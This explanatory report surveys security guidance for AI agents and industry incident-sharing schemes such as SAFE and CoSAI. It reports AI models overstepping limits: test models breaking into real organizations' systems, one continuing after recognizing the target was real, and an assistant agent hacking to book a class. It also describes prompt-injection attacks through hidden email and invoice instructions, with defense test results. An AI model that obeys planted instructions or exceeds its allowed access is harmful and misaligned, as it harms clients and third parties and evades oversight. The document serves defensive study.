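# Security guidelines for AI agents and the sharing of security findings across industry alliances

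## Background: AI agents, vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses

Security guidelines for AI agents are mostly voluntary recommendations on how to build, run and supervise software in which an AI model takes actions as well as producing text. Some come from government agencies and others from groups of companies. In August 2026 one such group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, also published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme under which companies would tell a common body what went wrong when an agent failed. People writing guidelines need these reports to learn from real failures, because information about most failures has so far stayed inside the company where they happened.

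### What an AI agent is made of

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human direction. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term has no settled definition. Its working description is a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, described agents as increasingly part of "mission-critical environments" when it announced joint guidance with agencies from four other countries in May.

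An accounting firm might put an agent in charge of its inbox. The agent reads incoming mail, looks up old correspondence and sends replies. The model is the trained AI system that takes in text and produces text, including requests for action. Its instructions are standing text from the software vendor and the firm, for example to answer routine questions and leave tax advice to the partners. The harness is the software around the model, which gives it context, passes its requests to tools and records what it does. The tools carry out the searching and sending. They need credentials, such as a password or an access key, to prove to the mail server that the agent may act for the firm. Memory holds notes from earlier tasks, such as one client's preference for getting invoices on Fridays. All of this runs in a runtime environment, which is a particular computer or cloud account with certain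 files and open network connections.

When a message arrives, the harness combines the instructions, any relevant memory and the message text, and sends them to the model. The model returns a request, say to search the mailbox for last year's invoice. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model has written a reply and the mail tool has sent it. Since every step passes through the harness, Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared it to an aircraft's flight recorder in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

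The Open Secure AI Alliance, the group behind SAFE, divides the same system more finely. *AI security has to be built in the open*, the text of its home page, lists seven layers, with separate ones for enforcement (allowing or blocking an action at the system it would affect) and for containment and recovery. The alliance complains there that much of the discussion of AI safety has looked only at the model.

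Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It is possible because everything reaches the model as text, with no firm boundary between the user's instructions and a stranger's. For example, a stranger could send an accounting firm an email that includes, perhaps in white letters on a white background, an instruction to collect all mail that mentions bank details and forward it to an outside address. A human clerk would not follow that instruction, but the firm's agent may. The Frontier Model Forum describes nearly the same case and points out that the attack needs three conditions at once: the agent reads mail from unknown senders, it can reach sensitive messages, and it can send mail out. Prompt injection is older than agents, but it matters more now because a successful attack can cause an agent to take action.

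### Why a failure may involve several companies

Suppose the attack works and the agent sends out the bank details. The model followed an order it should have ignored. The harness passed on the stranger's message without marking it as untrusted, and the mail tool sent the details to an unapproved address. The credentials gave access to the whole mailbox, though the task needed only a few recent messages. If the harness also saved the hidden order to memory, the leak could recur even after someone deleted the email. A stricter runtime environment might have blocked the unknown destination. The agent's instructions may never have mentioned forwarding.

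A change to almost any of these parts would have stopped the leak or made it smaller, but different companies control them. One company trained the model, another wrote the harness, a third supplied the mail tool, and a cloud provider runs the machines. The accounting firm chose the permissions, and the bank details belong to its clients, who made none of these choices. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility similarly among developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, outside parties whose services the agent interacts with, and users. These responsibilities are still unsettled. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.) The evidence is also split between companies. The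 harness vendor may have the log of what the agent did, while only the mail provider knows where the messages went.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a planted secret. According to Anthropic's instructions, the model had no internet access, but the runtime environment, which came from an outside contractor named Irregular, did. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data.

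Anthropic judged these incidents closer to a failure of harness and operations than to a failure of the model. That is a fair description of the open connection, where an instruction from one company did not match a network setting at another. But Anthropic developed the model it was judging, and one detail in its account counts against its judgment. In all four runs that hit this company, the model at some point recognized that the target was real but continued.

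### Five terms for what can go wrong

Duties to report, and the deadlines for doing so, hang on a few words that everyday speech treats as interchangeable.

| Term | Meaning | In the accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness in a system that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has | The agent reads strangers' mail, can open the whole mailbox and can send to any address |
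| Incident | An event in which someone or something actually accesses, harms or uses a system without authorization | The agent forwards clients' bank details to the attacker |
| Near miss | An event that could have become a harmful incident but did not | The agent prepares the forward, and an employee refuses to confirm it |
| Control failure | The failure of a safeguard, such as a permission, a network boundary or a monitor, to do its job | A filter for hidden orders lets the stranger's message through |
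| Finding | What an investigation establishes about a vulnerability, incident or near miss, in a form others can use | The filter misses white text on a white ground; a harmless test message lets other firms check theirs |

A vulnerability is a condition that can exist in a product for years, whereas an incident happens on a particular date and need not involve a flaw in any product. Anthropic drew this contrast between its own case and OpenAI's. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability, while Anthropic's models had used an open connection. A vendor can patch a software flaw, but a misconfigured network may leave nothing to patch, and the lesson for others is then how to check such settings.

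Luck can decide whether an event is a near miss or an incident. When the employee refuses to confirm the forward, a control has worked. If the forward had failed only because the agent's password happened to expire that morning, the clients would be just as safe, but the firm would have learned that none of its controls had worked. Both events are worth reporting, but neither has a victim who would force the firm to disclose it.

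It is harder to settle how close an event must come to an incident to count as a near miss. A firm may receive hostile messages every day, and few people would call each one its filter discards a near miss. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets the threshold at "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident, which still leaves much to judgment.

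A control failure is a smaller unit than a near miss or an incident. A near miss often contains one and an incident several, but many control failures have no consequences. If no safeguard ever existed, the gap is a vulnerability rather than a control failure. The control that fails may belong to a company that has never dealt with the agent. In another of Anthropic's cases, a model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a malware scanner at a security company, which, Anthropic believes, treated packages from the registry as safe to install. The model obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to gain further access.

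NIST, NSA and CISA also use the term "control incident". An agent causes one when it seriously oversteps its operator's limits and nobody, neither the operator nor an attacker, told it to. A prompt injection counts as an instruction, so the agencies would not treat the leak of the bank details as primarily a control incident, though it is plainly a cybersecurity incident. If the firm asked the agent to chase unpaid invoices and the agent, with no attacker involved, found a client's password in an old message and logged in to the client's books, that would be a control incident at the firm and a cybersecurity incident at the client. A payment that the agent made without approval could be a control incident without being a cybersecurity incident.

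The line between incidents and near misses also varies. US federal law, which the agencies quote, counts an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system or its information as an incident, so a forward that an employee stops just before it is sent might already qualify. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists how far a risk has materialized as one of seven dimensions of such systems' design. Two accurate tallies of "AI incidents" can therefore differ because they draw this line in different places.

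### What an industry alliance can compel

An industry alliance is an association of companies, often with nonprofits and researchers among them, that agree to work on a common problem. The Open Secure AI Alliance began on July 27, 2026 under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects. Two weeks later, Axios reported that it had more than 120 member organizations. An alliance has the powers its members give it. It can write rules and, if its charter allows, make them a condition of membership, but it cannot search a company's records, fine anyone, order a product off the market or bind companies that don't join. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed out at the launch. Two of those three had developed the models in that summer's best-known incidents. An alliance's guidance can later become binding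 through a contract or a regulation, if a large customer or a regulator adopts it.

### Four audiences for a disclosure

"Transparency" about a failed agent can mean telling the affected party, other members of an alliance, a government or the public. The accounting firm's clients need to hear quickly, and in detail, whose bank details leaked. Other companies with mail agents need to know how the hidden order got past the filter, but not the clients' names. A government may want to know whether the same attack is hitting many firms. The public has an interest in an accurate account, which takes longer, and a company that publishes the attacker's exact wording too early helps other attackers copy it.

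A company can be open with one audience and silent toward others, so a promise of transparency means little unless it specifies the audience. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated government body. NIST, NSA and CISA have separate practices for affected parties, government and the public, but no separate heading for other developers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the SAFE draft sets different deadlines for informing customers, the exchange and the public. Governments would take part in SAFE only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios.

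Anthropic identified its three incidents on July 24 and sent notices to Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27, before publishing on July 30. By then, it had still not reached one of the three organizations.

### Why the matter became urgent in summer 2026

OpenAI made the first in a series of disclosures on July 21, when it said that its models had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion during pre-release testing (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed its three cases, and in August it found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. Meta said that one of its models, told to hack a fictitious company, had broken into a real one with a website of the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Irregular had run that test too. Outside the laboratories, an Australian man's assistant agent resorted to hacking when asked to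 book a sold-out fitness class, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that several security specialists saw nothing new in agents leaving their test environments. They were more surprised that the laboratories had noticed the escapes so late and lacked the internal controls to detect them in real time.

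There was also no common place to report such incidents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) said that no broadly adopted framework existed for sharing AI operational failures in confidence. The foundation was promoting its own scheme, but MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, which presented a rival tool, also called every stage of flaw and incident reporting broken. Companies learned of one another's failures from public announcements. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its 141,006 test runs two days later. Anthropic found three break-ins, the oldest from April, and neither of the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed anything.

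## How industry coalitions write security guidance for agents

At least four industry bodies write security guidance for AI agents: the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the nonprofit standards organization OASIS Open; the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security practitioners; the Frontier Model Forum; and the Open Secure AI Alliance, the newest of the four. The guidance is voluntary, and whether companies follow it depends partly on who could take part in writing it, who paid for it, who wrote the first draft and who made the final decisions.

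### Contributors and voters in CoSAI

Any developer can take part in CoSAI's technical work for free, but a company that wants a vote on the governing board has to pay. CoSAI's *Join Us* lists annual dues of $1,300 for a university or a nonprofit trade association, $31,500 for a company with at least 2,000 employees and $70,000 for a premier sponsor. Each sponsor gets one vote regardless of its dues. According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, one representative of the Technical Steering Committee, which oversees the technical work, also sits on the board.

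The board appoints members of the steering committee, approves specifications and decides which documents should go on to become formal OASIS standards or be sent to international bodies such as ISO. An engineer whose employer is not a sponsor could write much of a document and still have no vote on its release. Sponsors have equal votes, so the largest companies can't outvote everyone else by paying more. But equal votes don't change which organizations become sponsors, and a security vendor can justify the dues more easily than a hospital that only uses agents. CoSAI lists people from Google and Cisco as co-chairs of the board, and people from IBM and Anthropic as co-chairs of the steering committee.

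### One paper from draft to publication

In January 2026, CoSAI published guidance on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools and data. MCP saves developers from writing a separate connection for every mail server or database an agent uses. But because many agents share the protocol, one bad habit in using it can expose many of them.

Workstream 4, CoSAI's working group on secure design for agents, wrote the paper. The group has a public GitHub repository, and anyone can read the archive of CoSAI's mailing list. People who want to change a CoSAI text should first raise the matter on the list or in a public comment thread on GitHub. OASIS Open (2026) credited sponsors and partner organizations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, with contributions to the paper. Adversa AI's *Model context protocol (MCP) risks* describes Adversa, a smaller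 security vendor, as co-leader of the paper's development.

Under rules that CoSAI (2024) adopted for its workstreams, the steering committee oversees their work and releases and reports to the governing board. OASIS Open's template for its open projects requires a special majority of the board for a release. The board approved CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) on January 8, according to the paper's title page, and OASIS announced it on January 27. The paper's back matter includes guidelines on using language models to draft CoSAI documents.

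A document's license determines whether a company may copy the guidance into its own manual, translate it or build a product on it. CoSAI's sponsors help choose its open-source licenses. The OASIS template requires steering committee members to sign a contributor license agreement, a contract that sets the terms on which a project may use what they write. If members represent an organization, the organization must sign one too, which makes it harder for an employer to reclaim the text.

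Guidance on a young technology goes out of date quickly. By the summer, CoSAI (2026) was already promising a second version of the MCP paper. Changes to CoSAI's separate framework of AI risks and controls go through a technical review and then a decision by the wider community.

### Quicker drafting at OWASP, closed membership at the Forum

OWASP puts more weight on speed. *Securing AI's New Frontier* (Sotiropoulos, 2025) cites the Alan Turing Institute's observation that formal standards take time, while open communities can move quickly without losing authority. Sotiropoulos co-leads OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, so he was recommending his own method, which relies on practitioners reviewing one another's work. But he had some evidence for it, since OWASP's project was already working on MCP security in April 2025, nine months before CoSAI published its paper.

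In June 2026 the initiative launched an Agentic Research Council to bring in academics, whom OWASP had previously involved only ad hoc. The council is meant to keep a public list of research topics, sponsor doctoral work and feed results into guidance and tools. Sotiropoulos called the initiative "expert backed, but community driven" in an interview with *Infosecurity Europe* (Poireault, 2026). He said the council's members had yet to agree on how to work and adopt "transparent charters", so it was unclear at launch who would set research priorities.

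Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It draws mainly on its member firms, with help from other scientists, and often addresses governments. In a March 2026 letter, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) answered a request for information on agent security from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. The forum called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness" and asked the center for guidance on how agents should get access to tools and interact safely with each other.

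The Forum's members have seen their models fail in ways that outsiders haven't, which makes their advice valuable. But readers of the letter cannot tell which firm argued for what, or what the firms left out because they disagreed. Most of the links on the letter's first page lead to material from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, including pages that introduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's security products.

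### The founding of the Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 founding partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Cisco, IBM, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the foundation itself. The founders wanted to build and share open tools for securing agents, and Nvidia contributed NOOA, a research harness that makes an agent's behavior easier to test and trace.

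The alliance grew quickly and had more than 120 member organizations by August 4, the first day of the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. It published the SAFE draft that day. Amazon joined the same day, and Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* also named Visa as a new member. On September 2, Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, which until then had been a partner without responsibility for governance. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* explained the move as a way to keep a single vendor from steering the group.

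OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing at the launch, and SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) found them still missing a week later. In late October the list of partners in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* had about 120 names. Besides Amazon and Visa, the additions since the first day included Intel, Okta, GitHub, Mozilla, Samsung Electronics and two model developers, Mistral and Cohere. None of the three absentees was on it. Neither was Meta, which is odd, because Meta had signed an open letter in favor of open-weight models with Nvidia and the Linux Foundation shortly before the launch. (An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published the numbers that training produced.)

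Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, called the reasons for the first three absences unclear. But according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed his company's decision to concern that people could turn open-weight models into weapons, and called for mandatory safety testing of all models. The three companies do not seem to object to the Linux Foundation itself, since all three were among the donors behind $12.5 million in grants for open-source security that the foundation announced in March 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026).

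The Open Secure AI Alliance is open to industry, researchers and government partners. Its home page has a link for enrolling but lists no price. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), another Linux Foundation project, charges between $5,000 and $370,000, depending on the membership level and the size of the company. Nonprofits, universities and governments can join AAIF for free but get no vote. In CoSAI, a university can buy a vote for $1,300.

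### Drafting SAFE in public

Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE and had a text ready eight days after the alliance's launch. All five sell products or services to companies that build or run AI systems. Hugging Face also had experience as the victim of a security incident.

The text is a request for comments (RFC), a draft that others can criticize before anyone adopts it, and it is stored in a public GitHub repository. A reader who finds a reporting deadline too short can open an issue explaining why, or submit a pull request, which is a proposed edit to the wording. Everyone can see the proposal and the discussion under it. Someone with control over the repository then accepts or rejects the edit.

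This last step matters most when a rule is disputed, and for SAFE it remains vague. In its August announcement, The Linux Foundation invited issues and pull requests but gave no closing date and didn't say who would rule on them. CoSAI's contributors, by contrast, know that a board of sponsors will vote at the end. The SAFE draft recommends that, once SAFE exists, it have independent governance with representatives from across the field. In September the alliance's home page still presented the draft as its current request for comments.

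SAFE would also be open to groups other than the companies that wrote it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists enterprise customers, independent security researchers, operators of critical infrastructure and government organizations among the draft's intended members. These groups have different interests from the drafters. For example, a customer whose data an agent leaked will probably want earlier and fuller notice than the company that sold the agent would want to give. Including these groups would make little difference if they joined only after the vendors had settled the rules.

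### Do members write rules that suit their products?

Security guidance can help the companies that write it sell their products. In the alliance's case, this suspicion starts with open models. Nvidia ended its launch statement by urging policymakers to treat open models and tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to avoid blanket restrictions on them. Muncaster reported that the Trump administration was then considering restricting such models. Nvidia has a commercial stake in the decision because companies need chips to run open models on their own machines. But developers of closed models need chips too, so Nvidia's interest is less one-sided than it looks.

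A commercial interest in open-weight models does not make the argument for them wrong. Hugging Face turned to one during the July intrusion after closed models refused to help with the forensic work, which is a good reason to have such models available. But the Linux Foundation conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall a model after release and modified copies are hard to trace. Nvidia also acknowledged the risks of misuse, but argued that they "do not disappear in closed systems".

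A second worry is that the guidance could favor members' own security tools. Nvidia's announcement of the SAFE draft also presented members' software, some of which depends on Nvidia's own. Cisco's DefenseClaw, which governs what agents do, runs on top of Nvidia's OpenShell, and CrowdStrike was adapting an Nvidia model to write queries for its Falcon LogScale product. Much of what members offered is open source and free, but a vendor whose tool becomes the default can still profit by selling support, hardware or a paid version. SAFE might one day publish reference configurations, which are recommended settings for others to copy. If one of them assumed a particular member's tool, that member would gain customers as a result of other companies' failures.

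John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster of his suspicion that many of the new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards "before governments step in". Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of Exabeam, wanted the major model developers to take part, and he wanted agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its scope. Vendors have a reason to avoid discussing liability, because they might have to pay. The SAFE proposal prioritizes learning over assigning blame. CoSAI has come closer to addressing liability with a framework, published in May 2026, for dividing responsibility for AI systems.

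The coalitions' defenders can point to their open repositories, their neutral hosts and the fact that anyone can test the advice.

An open repository lets outsiders see how a text changed and object in public, but participating requires staff time, and vendors have more of it than their customers do. A neutral host can stop one company from dominating the others. The Linux Foundation is neutral between Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, but it has campaigned for open weights alongside its members, so it is not neutral between open and closed models. The draft's promise to treat open and proprietary systems alike will be tested when someone reports an attack that used an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards.

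Testing is the best protection of the three. For example, the SAFE draft mentions blocking an agent's outgoing network connections unless someone has approved the destination. An accounting firm can try this on its own mail agent and see whether a planted instruction still makes the agent send out bank details. The result does not depend on who proposed the measure. But a test can only check existing advice, so it will not reveal a cheap safeguard that no coalition member sells and nobody thought to write down.

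### Where the coalitions overlap

The guidance on MCP is an example of how much work the various bodies repeat. In May, after OWASP's early work and CoSAI's paper, the US National Security Agency published its own treatment of the protocol's security, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Some repetition is useful, since an intelligence agency has different concerns from a software vendor, and agreement between them would make the advice more credible. But a small firm has to work out whether two documents that use different terms give the same advice. The AI Alliance, another coalition, instead summarized CoSAI's paper for its own readers, which takes less work than writing new guidance.

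The bodies also share members. IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Snyk and Zscaler are premier sponsors of CoSAI and partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance. Google and Anthropic, which stayed out of the alliance, hold leading posts in CoSAI. Shared members can carry ideas from one group to another, but the same few specialists may have to review several drafts at once. CoSAI has tried to coordinate more formally by giving OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance seats on its steering committee. The Cloud Security Alliance has meanwhile set up its own AI security foundation, whose focus for 2026 is agents.

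The Linux Foundation, which hosts the alliance, also hosts Akrites, a related project to defend critical open-source software against attackers who use AI. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on June 25 with a shared response team and a single process for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling a product's maker about a flaw privately before publishing it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all back Akrites, according to Techzine. In principle, Akrites would handle flaws in open-source code and SAFE would study what went wrong around an agent, but one event can involve both. If an agent escaped its test environment through an unknown flaw in an open-source library, Akrites would need the details of the flaw at once and in secret, while SAFE would want to know why the agent tried to escape and why no monitor stopped it.

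## What the guidance asks of people who build and run agents

People who build or run agents can find most current security advice in the Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief, CoSAI's papers, an OWASP list of top risks, and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the joint government guidance of May 1, 2026. ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security agency, wrote that guidance with CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

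The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job needs. Design and configuration risks arise when its setup is insecure from the start. Behavior risks cover agents that pursue a goal in harmful ways, with or without an attacker's help. Structural risks come from failures that spread through connected agents and tools, and accountability risks come from actions that nobody can trace to a cause. OWASP compiled its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 experts and sorted it by type of failure. According to Giskard (2025), the list begins with goal hijacking, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privileges, and ends with rogue agents.

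### An invoice with hidden instructions

CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) includes a worked example of an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, compares them with purchase orders and proposes payments. It is allowed to make small payments by itself. Suppose a furniture maker runs such an agent without any of the recommended controls. The agent shares an account with other programs, and that account can change anything in the finance system. An attacker who has taken over a timber supplier's mailbox sends an invoice for a genuine order. The invoice contains a hidden note telling any AI assistant that the supplier has a new bank account and that the records need updating before payment.

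The harness passes the whole document to the model. If the model treats the note as part of its task, it requests a change to the supplier's record and then payment, and the finance system carries out both. The attacker receives the money for this invoice and later ones until the real supplier complains. The log shows only that the shared account changed a record.

How often a model follows such a note depends on the model and the test. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks, with instructions planted in material the agents would read. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. GPT-5 was among the more vulnerable models, yet it finished the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would usually have missed the attack.

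Attack success was lower in a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. But attackers can always try again, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in an earlier competition, most models broke nearly every tested rule within ten tries.

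### Instructions and filters for the model

The easiest defense is to tell the model to ignore instructions it finds in documents. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on a subset of attacks and tasks where agents had done especially badly, and the attacks' average success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Classifiers that screen text for attacks lowered the rate only to about 44%. The warnings raised one Gemini model's usefulness by 42 percentage points and lowered one Gemma model's by 17.

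Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, found the opposite ranking with two small open-weight models. A warning in the prompt barely changed how often the smaller model followed the attacker (67% before, 65% after), while marking outside text as untrusted and adding a detector reduced the rate to 12%. For the larger model, the warning reduced the rate from 86% to 55%, and marking plus the detector reduced it to zero. So a company can't assume a filter that worked on one model will work on the next.

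These tests also used fixed attacks, and real attackers adapt. Aljumaily and colleagues cite research in which attacks got past 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success was near zero for most of them. Training the model helps somewhat. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) compares two versions of a model given the same written rules about using as little access as possible, and the version with special training completed tasks safely 34 percentage points more often.

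The Frontier Model Forum calls such measures probabilistic, because they make an attack less likely to work without ruling it out. It recommends combining them with deterministic controls, which are limits enforced outside the model, so no text the model reads can remove them. Most of the controls below are deterministic.

### A separate identity for each agent

CoSAI and the government agencies both want every agent to have its own identity, distinct from those of human users and other programs. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, listing all agents in a registry and refusing access to unlisted ones. For agents that need more assurance, CoSAI would also tie the identity to a signed record of the agent's code and model, so that an attacker who swapped the model couldn't keep using the old credentials.

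When a clerk at the furniture maker started a session, the agent would receive a credential naming both the agent and the clerk. The hidden note would still work, because the request to change the bank account would come from the right agent with valid credentials. But investigators could see which agent made the change and for whom, and they could shut that agent out without locking out every program on a shared account.

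Security specialists call this kind of failure a confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The agencies warn that it can delay detection because the log entries look normal. The case for separate identities rests on expert judgment and long experience with other software. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) reports a relevant test that compared a credential restricted to the task with one that was also tied to its rightful holder. Tying the credential to its holder prevented no additional harm, which is unsurprising because the attacks worked through the model and involved no stolen credentials.

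### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job needs. CoSAI's invoice agent can read invoices, read but not change purchase orders, and make payments within strict limits. Its credentials expire quickly, and CoSAI suggests lifetimes of seconds to minutes for authority that a user delegates to an agent. Under these limits, the request to change the supplier's bank account at the furniture maker would fail, because the agent has no permission to edit supplier records.

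This control has the best evidence. Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and ran them on five small models. He recorded each request a model made after reading the attacker's text, then submitted the identical request with a broad credential and with credentials restricted to the task. With the broad credential, between 8.9% and 37.8% of decisions led to harmful actions, depending on the model. The restricted credentials prevented all of these actions without blocking any legitimate requests. The attacks misled the models just as often, but the service rejected the resulting harmful requests. However, Hagverdiyev set the permissions for each scenario himself and did not check whether the agents' final answers were correct.

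Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, used an operating system kernel to enforce agents' permissions and tested this on AgentDojo, a public test that plants attackers' instructions in simulated tasks. The tasks involved banking and workplace chat. Across 249 attack cases, each run three times, the attacks' success rate fell from 48% to 7%. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%. This drop was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real loss. The permissions came from AgentDojo's own solutions, so they fitted each task better than a busy administrator's would.

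All the attacks that still succeeded used functions the task needed. About half sent money to the attacker through the same function the agent used to pay bills. Short-lived credentials don't prevent these attacks, because the agent misuses them while they are valid. They protect against credential theft, but neither experiment measured how well.

Least privilege also becomes harder to judge when several agents work together. Alhindi built an accounts-payable team of five agents, none of which could read untrusted mail, see private data and take action all at once. The Frontier Model Forum reports a proposal to hold every agent to nearly the same limit. But when Alhindi sent in an invoice with a hidden note much like the furniture maker's, the agents passed the note to the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs. In 7 of those 23 runs, the coordinating agent changed the supplier's bank account.

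Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the mail with an ordinary program that extracted a few fields, such as the invoice number and the total. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent. The furniture maker could do the same, since it might not need a model at that step. A company whose agent summarizes customers' letters could not, because the agent has to read the untrusted text.

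Who sets the permissions also matters. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models that managed their own use of privileges, with 500 attack cases per model in each of two agent designs. Carefully written attacks succeeded 91% of the time on average in one design and 79% in the other.

### Tool allow-lists and checks outside the model

An allow-list names the tools an agent may use. A policy check also evaluates each request before it takes effect. In CoSAI's sample rule, the invoice agent may pay only if it is acting for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70.

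For this rule to help the furniture maker, the approved list must contain bank accounts as well as names. The timber supplier is a real supplier, so checking only the name would let the payment go to the wrong account. The agent must also be unable to change the list. In Alhindi's seven bad runs, the agent altered the list of payees that later payments would rely on.

Aljumaily and colleagues compared four versions of such checks in a test environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools. They tested each version against 33 working variants of the attacks, some of which used disguised addresses or values.

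| Check | What it would ask about a payment | Variants let through, of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | May this agent use the payment tool? | 27 |
| Simple check of details | Do the recipient and amount look acceptable? | 18 |
| Stricter check of details | Are they still acceptable once any disguise is removed? | 6 |
| Permission tied to the task | Does this payment belong to the job the user asked for? | 1 |

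An allow-list alone is therefore weak protection, and a carelessly written policy is not much better. With the two real models, the attacker's request reached the strictest check in 64% and 84% of the attack runs, and the check let through 1.3% and 7.7%. Harmful behavior within the rules is still possible. If the attacker inflates an invoice but keeps it under the limit and payable to the usual account, no rule about recipients will catch it, though comparing it with the purchase order might.

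CaMeL, a design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, tracks where each piece of data came from. At the furniture maker, it could refuse any payment whose account number came from a supplier's document instead of the company's own records. Aljumaily and colleagues report that a system using CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for a system with no defense. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that the size of the drop depends on the model.

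Such checks are easiest to write when an agent has a few well-defined tools. The agents in Nguyen and colleagues' tests had only a general command line, which they used for everything from editing files to contacting outside services. Coding agents often need command-line access, which is a far broader permission than being allowed to pay an approved supplier.

### Isolation of the runtime

Isolation limits what an agent's program can reach on its computer and over the network. If the hidden note contained an instruction to send the furniture maker's price lists to an outside address, a block on unapproved destinations would stop the transfer. The payment would still go through, since the agent must be able to reach the bank.

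CoSAI (2026), an August post about sandboxes, distinguishes containment, which determines what an agent can reach, from authority, which determines what it may do there. The Australian assistant that was asked to book a fitness class canceled a stranger's reservation through access it legitimately had, so no sandbox would have prevented the cancellation.

Isolation is most useful when an attacker controls the agent's software as well as the text it reads. Alhindi simulated this by replacing the model with a script that made every request the attacker needed. The kernel stopped 73% of the attacks that had succeeded with unlimited permissions. The test measured isolation and restricted permissions together. The prototype also ran on an emulated computer, in a configuration that the kernel's mathematical proofs do not cover.

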